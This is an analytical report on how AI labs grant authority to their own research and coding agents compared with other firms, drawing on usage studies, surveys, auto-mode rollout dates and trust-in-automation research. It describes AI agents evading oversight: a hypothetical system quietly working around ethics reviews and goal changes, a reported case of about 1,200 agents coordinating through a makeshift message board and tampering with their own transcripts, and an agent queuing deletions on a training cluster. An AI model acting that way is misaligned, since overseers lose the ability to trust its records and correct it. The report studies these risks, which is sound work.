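In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues consider a lab whose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If AI agents doing the research raised the yearly gain to ninefold, the lab would make a year's normal progress in six months, because two threefold gains multiply to nine. Stix and colleagues expect a lab to replace its research agents as soon as it has better ones, which leaves little time to test each new model.

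Releasing a new model every few months makes it hard to base an agent's authority on its track record, because that record belongs to a particular model. With each release, the lab must either start a new record or assume that the new model will behave like its predecessor. A lab running thousands of agents can build a long record quickly, but some failures take months to show up, such as a flaw that an agent introduced into the next model's training.

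Stix and colleagues also describe how an agent could gain authority it doesn't deserve by succeeding at its work. In their hypothetical, a lab tells an AI system to improve AI research, and it cuts the cost of training to a third. Impressed, its developers give it harder work, more resources and more freedom. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal. Each time it quietly works around one of these obstacles, its results improve, and training reinforces the habit.

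They wrote this in April 2025, when there was no public evidence of what access the labs gave their internal systems. They thought a lab might let agents add code directly to its codebase, since agents could write it faster than people could review it. They also saw the choice as strategic. Wider access helps an agent with difficult work and may give the lab an advantage, but it makes the agent harder to oversee.

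### Six barriers, and whether a lab has them

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not the technology. If so, it makes sense to ask which of the usual obstacles to adoption a lab shares.

**Learning to use the product.** Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people need time to adapt their habits to a new product and learn its risks. A lab's engineers get a head start because they use an agent before it goes on sale and can ask the people who trained it when something goes wrong. But they also run into its faults first. Stix and colleagues expect labs to discover many of an internal system's weaknesses only by using it at work. A customer who adopts the same agent six months later benefits from what the lab found.

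**Tacit knowledge.** Much of what workers know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An agent at an insurance company may not know which claims an experienced clerk would question, and its vendor can't easily find out. Labs have a large advantage here. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows and expertise in them. Partly for this reason, and partly because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, the paper forecasts that AI may automate AI research before most other work. Its coauthors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know these workflows from the inside but also have an interest in the forecast. Research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, is harder to pass on. In the scenario *AI 2027*,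 even Agent-3 struggles with it, because feedback is slow and there is little data to learn from.

A lab doesn't have to procure its own agents. Alexander describes how a hospital got a sepsis-prediction tool. The medical director sat through long meetings and made an official decision, and the hospital then paid millions of dollars, hired IT experts and sent its doctors to training sessions. A lab employee only has to open the agent. The lab still has to decide how much computing power its own agents may use, since a chip running an agent for an engineer can't serve a paying customer at the same time.

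**Limits on sharing data.** A bank may hesitate to let an outside company's agent read its customers' records. When a lab's own agent reads the lab's code, nothing leaves the company. But a lab's model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model, are unusually valuable secrets, so the lab has good reason to restrict even its own agents' access to them.

Labs face much less sector regulation than hospitals, which have to satisfy bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the regulator of medical devices. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal research use of AI or don't specify what a lab should report.

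**Distrust of the vendor** disappears as a barrier when a lab adopts its own agent, because the buyer and the seller are the same company. The lab also loses a useful safeguard. A hospital has its own reasons to check a vendor's claims, and the failure of Epic's sepsis tool shows why it should. Stix and colleagues add that a lab has less incentive to make an internal system safe than to make a product safe, because a safer product is more useful to customers and improves the company's reputation.

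### What still slows a lab down

Labs in a race still have a reason to keep people in charge of their largest training runs, even if they let agents run small experiments freely. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, so an agent that ruins a run can waste months as well as computing power. Rivals keep advancing while the lab starts again.

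A security breach could do even more damage. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. Those spies are human, but an AI agent with wide access gives an attacker one more thing to hijack, and it can also cause a breach by itself. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on an evaluation. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A lab judging the agents by their record would have relied on those transcripts.

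Agents also still fail at parts of the work. Early in 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* said that models wrote most of the code at labs but had trouble running experiments over several days and rarely produced an interesting hypothesis. Models have improved since then, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Hyperdimensional also doubts that a lab can easily automate decisions about which projects get computing power, since staff settle these by arguing, recruiting allies and persuading managers.

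The barriers that labs avoid are therefore mostly the difficulties of getting started with agents. The risk of serious errors, which Narayanan and Kapoor point to, remains, and it is almost the only thing left to slow a lab down. Where an agent's mistakes do little harm, or where nobody notices them, the lab has little reason to hold back.

### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and most of the others were academics. Among other things, they were asked whether labs would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research or keep them for themselves.

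Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on things such as the company's culture or government intervention. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure seems safer because it comes with a breakdown of the answers.

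The most common reason for secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. Scarce computing power came up in ten. A former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a lab would gain more by using the model internally than by selling access. The main argument on the other side, also raised in ten interviews, was that labs need money. A startup founder thought people overrated the chances of secrecy, because labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue.

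These answers are only indirect evidence about authority, but some participants addressed it more directly. One professor predicted that once AI could run whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans".

The interviews also suggest how familiarity might affect a lab's staff. Researchers at labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former lab researcher attributed this to having seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Someone with that experience might trust an agent because models are improving quickly, before the agent itself has done much to earn that trust. Participants also mentioned that people who already believe in AI progress tend to join labs, and that labs have a financial motive to exaggerate.

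Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. One author developed the coding scheme alone, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages.

### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their coauthor Thomas Larsen published a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, had brought them together and wrote the first draft.

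They agree that AI will behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as companies become convinced that AI is reliable enough and build workflows for it. They also expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically.

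Some of this common ground has held up poorly. All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but one of OpenAI's models had already disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry by the time *AI is Not Normal Technology* appeared in 2026.

The advice in *AI 2027* has held up better. The paper says that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centers and tech companies. By that standard, the session in which Claude queued deletions on Anthropic's training cluster looks worrying, although an agent with access to a cluster has far less control than one running a data center. In a footnote, *AI 2027* adds that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI in the future, after rigorous proof that it is safe, but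 says that level of assurance is far off.

Both camps also believe that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, but they disagree about how likely it is. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will produce an explosion of new capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold progress back. Both want information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to reach people outside the companies quickly.

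The article describes how industries adopt AI and how labs should treat it. This does not settle how labs will treat their own agents. The two cases lead to different expectations on five questions.

| Question | If labs widen authority as agents prove reliable | If the fast-delegation case is right |
|---|---|---|
| Do labs move faster than other firms? | They start earlier, but want similar evidence before granting similar authority | They grant broad authority much sooner and on weaker evidence |
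| What happens to employees' checking? | Experienced users check less where the agent does well and keep checking where it fails | They check less of everything as they get used to the agent |
| What does automated research do to human approval? | People keep approving the expensive steps | Approval becomes the slowest step, and labs remove it |
| What does competition do? | The cost of failures keeps controls in place | A lab loosens its controls to keep up with its rivals |
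| Can a lab reverse course? | It narrows an agent's authority after a failure, and people take the work back | It can change the settings, but it depends too much on its agents to do without them |

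## How labs' use of agents compares with other firms'

Labs use agents far more than their customers do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, measured the difference for OpenAI's products. It compared OpenAI's own workers with people on business and enterprise accounts and with individuals on free or personal plans.

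Their main measure is Codex's share of the output tokens each group generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined. Tokens are the small units of text a model reads and writes. A high share suggests people mostly hand work to an agent instead of asking a chatbot about it. Automated classifiers sorted the requests by type, so the researchers didn't read them.

| June 2026 | OpenAI workers | Outside organizations | Individuals |
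|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow, or "skill", that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Growth was fastest among people who aren't software developers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of these users had grown 189-fold at outside organizations, 137-fold among individuals and 12-fold inside OpenAI since August 2025. The multiples are largest for the groups that started with almost no such users.

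OpenAI's workers also run their agents for longer. On June 11, the median employee's agents were active for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, which is possible because Johnston and colleagues add up the time of agents running in parallel. That total could come from three agents working around the clock or from dozens of short jobs, so it doesn't show how long any one agent went without a person looking at it.

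### Average users and total tokens

The 63.3% figure makes outside organizations look closer to OpenAI than they are, because a few heavy users account for most of the tokens. Suppose three engineers on a team of four use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while the fourth uses only Codex and generates 22,000. Codex then accounts for 88% of the team's tokens, but the average of the engineers' individual Codex shares is 25%.

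Codex produced 88.3% of the tokens for engineers at outside organizations as a group, but only 26.8% for the average engineer there, five times the share at the start of the year. For the average OpenAI engineer, the share was 99%.

The gap is much wider outside engineering. Codex produced 1.9% of tokens for the average lawyer at an outside organization, compared with more than 85% for the average lawyer at OpenAI. Codex's share was therefore more than 40 times as high for OpenAI's lawyers as for outside lawyers, while the difference for engineers was less than fourfold. Much of the difference between OpenAI and its customers thus comes from the staff least expected to adopt a coding agent.

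Even the gap between engineers is probably overstated, because Johnston and colleagues could see only the use of OpenAI's products. An engineer who asks ChatGPT the occasional question and writes all her code with Claude Code would count as someone who doesn't use agents. There may be many such engineers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, notes that enterprise use of OpenAI's products was flat from October to December 2025, while Claude Code was spreading quickly through companies. OpenAI's own employees are probably miscounted less often, since they have an obvious reason to prefer Codex.

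Codex use is also an imperfect measure of agent use. About 60% of exchanges in Codex involved an external tool, but so did 22% of those in ChatGPT. The Next Web points out that all the statistics come from a company that profits from selling the product. Two of the academics worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI. These problems don't eliminate a gap as large as the one between the lawyers, but they are a reason not to put much weight on the exact numbers for engineers.

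### How many months behind?

Johnston and colleagues write that usage at OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like usage at outside organizations in June 2026. Engineers had moved further toward agents than other departments had. By that comparison, the outside organizations were six to eleven months behind OpenAI.

OpenAI shifted to Codex quickly once it started. Through August 2025, its average worker generated less than 10% of their tokens in Codex. The average engineer passed 50% by December and 90% by March. The legal and recruiting departments were still near zero in January, reached about 20% in early April and then rose to 75% within a month. OpenAI was holding training sessions and encouraging every department to use Codex at the time.

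The legal department probably could not have built up a record of Codex's performance on legal work in that month. Its staff may have relied on what the engineers had learned, or on encouragement from the company. This fits the fast-delegation case better than the normal-technology view, but it is evidence only about use.

The lag is longer when measured by the share of people using agents. The Next Web reports that roughly 40% of OpenAI's employees used Codex in August 2025. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, the share at outside organizations was just above zero that month and rose to around 17% by June 2026, still less than half of OpenAI's share ten months earlier.

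Agents also improved during those months. Anthropic estimates that the length of task an AI model can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, so that length would grow roughly three- to sevenfold over six to eleven months. OpenAI's staff therefore moved their work to agents much weaker than those its customers had when the customers reached the same stage. The staff may have needed less evidence that the agents were reliable, or they may have got it sooner because they worked alongside the people who built the agents. The usage data can't distinguish between these explanations. A third possibility is that OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its employees use, while customers have to pay for it.

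### Whether other firms are catching up

Two studies that OpenAI published in August 2026 suggest that many other firms are adopting agents more slowly than OpenAI did. Even if they are eight months behind now, they may take longer than that to reach OpenAI's current level of use.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by output tokens per active user. It calls the top tenth "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June, so the spread between firms is growing quickly. OpenAI concludes that the leaders are pulling away, but it redraws the ranking every month, so the leaders in June may not be the firms that led in January.

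The companion study, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026), links account records to workers' roles and to the finances of public companies. Its sample of workers six months after adoption covers more than 1,500 organizations and 17 million messages. Among US public companies, adopters tend to be larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than non-adopters. The study concludes that firms differ widely in how fast, how broadly and for what purposes they adopt AI, and that they are still learning how to fit it into their work.

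Firms with access to the same models use them very differently, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for the economy. "Other firms" as a group are therefore a poor comparison for a lab, since the firms at the top of the ranking have so little in common with those in the middle.

Most of these figures measure how much firms use agents. Plugin use comes closest to measuring authority, because plugins can connect an agent to a company's data and tools. Each week, 9% of active users at typical firms use a plugin, compared with 21% at frontier firms and 95% at OpenAI. But these percentages don't distinguish plugins that only let an agent read a sales database from those that let it change the records. OpenAI also says that frontier firms set clear rules on where agents may operate and how people review riskier decisions, but it doesn't say how many firms do so or what the rules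 are.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

According to Anthropic's figures, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026 the share was above 80%. In September it was above 90%, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) links the figure to the S-1, the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

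The size of the rise from May to September is uncertain because Anthropic has counted its code in more than one way. The May figure covers lines merged into production that the company could trace to Claude. It is conservative, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders had already been quoting 90% or more for a broader count that includes scripts and experiments. If the September figure uses the broader count, some of the apparent rise since May comes from the change in definition. The overall rise, from almost nothing to most of the code, is far too large to be explained this way.

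The share doesn't show who reviewed the code or who had the right to merge it, but Anthropic has disclosed a little about both. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

People at Anthropic still review code, but they can't be reading all of it as they did before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would now need a full eight-hour working day to read the same share. With the 45-fold increase in output that TecStudio reports, the same reading would take 45 hours a day.

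The team that builds Claude Code says none of its members has a complete picture of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, which suggests that AI systems did most of the reviewing. The team also says it still lacks one of the controls it wants.

Another Anthropic team, platform engineering, relies on agents more for writing code than for merging it. Katelyn Lesse, who leads the team, told a conference in October 2026 that Claude writes all of its code, according to *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site DoNews. Engineers design the systems and work out how to verify the results. When the team moved a large codebase from one programming language to another, people designed the checks, while agents wrote the components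 and did much of the checking. Agents may also repair failing tests without a human. But Anthropic was still considering how to let them change the actual codebase directly, and Lesse said engineering managers remained very cautious about it.

Agents therefore wrote 100% of the code but were still limited in what they could do alone. The team gave them authority over tests first and was considering the codebase next, the order that the argument from demonstrated reliability predicts. This is one manager's account, and Lesse also said that the boundary was moving, but it is more informative about authority than the 90% figure. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads is also more informative, and it is much lower, at 26% according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

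Outsiders can inspect a little of OpenAI's code, because the company develops Codex in a public repository. The research group Epoch AI analyzed 7,524 changes merged there between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. The analysis confirms that agents have raised output at a lab, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

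### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and Claude divide decisions, which bears more directly on authority than a count of lines of code. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then credited each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

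Anthropic similarly says that its own engineers supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. Customers and lab staff therefore appear to hand over the same kind of decision. But the analysis doesn't separate sessions by employer, so it's unclear whether lab staff keep 70% of the planning or much less.

Claude took more actions between instructions when the person giving them seemed more expert at the task. A typical prompt set off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, but the figure was about five for novices and about twelve for experts. The difference persisted when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work of similar value. Lab engineers are mostly experts in what they ask for, so they would probably get longer runs out of an agent than the average customer, even if the lab and the customer's company had identical rules.

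These percentages are seriously limited as a measure of control. Every decision counts equally, even the decision to run a command that deletes a database. A model made all of the judgments by reading transcripts. The analysis also excludes sessions with no person present to give instructions, although Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions, so the 70% figure overstates how much planning people do across all use of Claude Code.

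The kind of work also changed over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in operating software can affect a running system right away, so outside users, too, were moving agents toward tasks where errors can do more harm.

### Who got auto mode first

Default settings are a better guide than usage to how much authority agents have, and the dates for Claude Code's auto mode allow a direct comparison between a lab and its customers.

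| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode becomes available on Team plans as a research preview |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| By August 7 | It is the default for Anthropic's own staff |
| August 14 | It becomes the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans |
| October 22 | Anthropic announces that it will become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week |

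Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the launch of auto mode in March. At launch, a Team customer's administrator had to approve the feature before anyone there could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Less than five months later, auto mode was the default for Team customers who had not chosen something else.

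Anthropic doesn't say when its own staff switched, only that they had by August 7, so their lead over individual subscribers could have been a week or many months. Enterprise customers were to follow in about a month, but that seems to have taken longer. On October 22, Anthropic was still promising to email enterprise administrators before auto mode became their default, and it gave no date.

Changing the default for staff before customers is consistent with caution, but also with a lab simply giving its agents authority sooner than others were willing to. Software companies routinely try features on their own staff first, and Anthropic spent several months testing auto mode's safety before it changed the public default. Without the date when Anthropic's staff switched, it is unclear whether the company waited for evidence from those tests before changing its own default or whether its staff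 were part of the test.

Enterprise customers had a safeguard that individual subscribers lacked, because someone other than the person using the agent could consider the change first. At Anthropic, the same company built the classifier and decided that its staff should rely on it.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which is more permissive than auto mode. Many users outside labs had therefore already given their agents more freedom to act without approval than Anthropic's staff do by default, though some may have been working in sandboxes.

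### A fairer comparison

Comparing a lab with the whole economy mixes up how labs differ from other companies with how software work differs from other work. Agents are well suited to coding, and labs employ unusually many people who write code. The fairest comparison is with other companies whose engineers are keen on agents.

Even within the technology industry, though, there is no standard pace. OpenAI found that the gap between frontier and typical firms was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. A leading software company may be much like a lab, but a typical one isn't.

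*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, began building a substitute for auto mode before Anthropic released it. Zhou's version sent each action that Claude proposed to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% automatically and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Nuro had arrived at nearly the same arrangement as Anthropic for the same reason. Engineers disliked approving every action, and the company considered it too dangerous to skip the checks.

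Nuro also lets agents work overnight. One that Zhou started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes for engineers to review. The agents look for ways to improve the scores of Nuro's driving software, so they can measure whether an experiment helped. This is very similar to how labs use agents to run AI experiments.

People at these firms still choose what to check themselves. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on other teams' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. At Garner Health, an engineering manager set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers to promote its product, so their examples don't show how common such care is. But much like Lesse's team, they give the agent more freedom where a mistake is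 easy to catch and less where it would reach other people or a live system.

On this evidence, labs look like early adopters of agents, roughly six months to a year ahead of the average business customer and probably less far ahead of the keenest software firms. There is little sign that they have adopted approval settings that other firms refuse. It is harder to judge whether they accept weaker evidence before widening agents' authority. OpenAI's early adoption of much weaker agents suggests that they might, though the caution of Anthropic's engineering managers suggests that they don't always.

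Labs do differ in kind from other firms in what their agents can access. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging option responsible in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Nuro's agent could also have investigated a problem like this, but its changes waited until morning for an engineer to read them. Claude was working on live jobs, so a mistake could have damaged more of them before there was any change for an engineer to review.

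## How experience with agents changes what employees check

An engineer who has worked with an agent for a year approves more of its actions without reading them, and lets it run for longer, than one who started last week. If the normal-technology view is right, she does this because she has learned which work the agent does well, and she still watches the rest closely. She may instead have got used to the agent and check less of everything, as the fast-delegation case holds. She approves more in either case, so we need evidence about what she still checks to tell which view is right.

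### Calibrated trust, complacency and the O-rings

Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and on ships long before coding agents existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system too much, and after it malfunctioned they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

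Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which is how much a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. An engineer whose trust is highly specific might let an agent edit the faulty training pipeline unwatched but read every command that deletes saved copies of the model. If her trust were less specific, she would decide that the agent is good and let it do both unwatched. The argument that labs widen authority as agents prove reliable depends on high functional specificity, because a record of good edits is little evidence about deletions.

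Experience with agents may not make employees better at checking them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of complacency, which sets in when a person has to monitor automation while other tasks compete for attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions also did not stop people from making mistakes when an automated decision aid was imperfect. Lab staff face roughly the same competition for attention. In one week in June, nearly nine in ten Codex users at OpenAI ran at least two agents at once.

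The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organization can go wrong even when its experts aren't complacent and are examining the problem. She called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which departures from a safety norm become ordinary. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they tried repeated fixes, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan had expected to find managers who broke the rules, but NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says that NASA "continually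 expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

NASA's experience complicates the argument that a record of reliability justifies trust, because NASA had such a record too, and every successful flight added to it. If a lab's agent occasionally does something nobody asked for and no harm follows, the lab could treat each episode as another reason to relax. Whether that is sensible depends on whether anyone found out why no harm followed.

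### What Anthropic's engineers handed over in 2025

The most detailed account of how a lab's staff decide what to delegate is now more than a year old. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its best models then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which it has since replaced several times.

In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier by their own recollection. When asked how much of their work they could "fully delegate" to Claude, more than half chose the lowest of five equal bands, 0–20%. The survey did not define the phrase, so some people may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light look. Even so, the gap between 59% and 0–20% is large enough to show that people were supervising most of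 what Claude did.

In the interviews, people said they delegated work that was easy to verify, self-contained, or unimportant enough that a mistake wouldn't matter. This fits the normal-technology view. But they also delegated work that bored them, and how boring a task is doesn't indicate whether an agent will do it well. One person said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it.

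One engineer compared learning to trust Claude with learning to trust Google Maps. The engineer first used the app only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes that were familiar except for the last mile, and finally for the daily commute, taking whatever route it suggested. The engineer likened the unfamiliar routes to asking Claude for code in SQL, a database language the engineer didn't know, while still writing familiar Python by hand. This sounds gradual, but Claude's first independent work was, oddly, the work this engineer was least able to judge. And a driver who always takes the suggested route stops finding out whether another would have been faster. That hardly matters with directions, since a bad route adds a few minutes and the driver still notices when the car ends up in the wrong place.

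Other engineers instead used Claude only on subjects they knew, so that they could check its work. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Someone without experience would have missed the problem. Using Claude well takes coding skills that may fade as people rely on it, a difficulty Anthropic calls the paradox of supervision.

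Usage records also show employees steering agents less, even as the work became harder. Anthropic analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the average longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Average task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

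The survey probably reached the more enthusiastic staff. About half of the responses came through a post on the company's internal message channels, the interviewees were the first 53 to reply, and the questionnaire asked for names. Anthropic later surveyed roughly 9,700 Claude users about how much of their work AI could handle. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, a third put the share at 30–60% and about 18% put it higher. These respondents weren't lab staff, and people who say AI could handle a task may not actually hand it over.

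### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a much larger study, based on usage records instead of opinions. It compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, including people outside the company. A turn here is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

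| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. In its account, newcomers approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work without approving each action and step in when something goes wrong.

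The figures have other possible explanations, and Anthropic lists two. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Claude Code also started everyone in manual approval at the time, so some of the change may come from people switching to the setting they had always wanted. A third possibility is that the users who reached 750 sessions were relaxed about approvals from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day.

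Most interruptions don't appear to be safety checks. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, and in the largest group, at 32%, people were supplying missing context or corrections. In another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption can save an hour of work in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to stop a command that deletes a directory.

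Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is the best public evidence that people at a lab loosened their supervision as the agent improved, but it has two weaknesses. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. A better agent also gives people less to correct, so interventions would have fallen even if the engineers had watched as closely as before.

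This is the study behind Anthropic's claim of a "deployment overhang", in which people grant models less latitude than the models can handle. One reason for the claim is that the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If the models' ability had been the only limit, the length should have jumped with each new release. The steady growth suggests that something else also limited it, such as the time people need to build trust or find more ambitious work to hand over. The other main reason is the fall in interventions inside the company. Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, though it warns that this measures the difficulty of the task and not how long Claude runs.

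The METR estimate is for a success rate of 50%, in tests where failure has no consequences. A model that succeeds half the time at five-hour tasks is capable of them, but few people would want it to do them unsupervised. Narayanan draws this distinction between capability and reliability. The overhang claim counts against the version of the fast-delegation case in which users hand over everything as soon as a model can manage it, but it doesn't show that they hand over authority where the model has proved reliable. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions that customers' Claude-based agents took on the simplest tasks, against 67% on highly complex ones. One reason is convenience, since, as Anthropic points out, approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply.

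### What a 97% approval rate means

By August 2026, Anthropic had figures showing that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It had put the rate at 93% in an earlier post.

An attentive person would approve nearly everything an agent asks to do, because nearly all of it is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is paying attention. When Anthropic ran its auto mode classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions, the classifier evaluated every action and wrongly blocked only 0.4%. An approval rate isn't very informative unless one also knows how many of the requests were bad.

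Other figures from August are harder to explain away. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and about 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands through without a prompt, and many of these rules were very broad. A rule that always allows Python, for instance, lets the agent write and run any Python program, even though it appears to permit only one tool.

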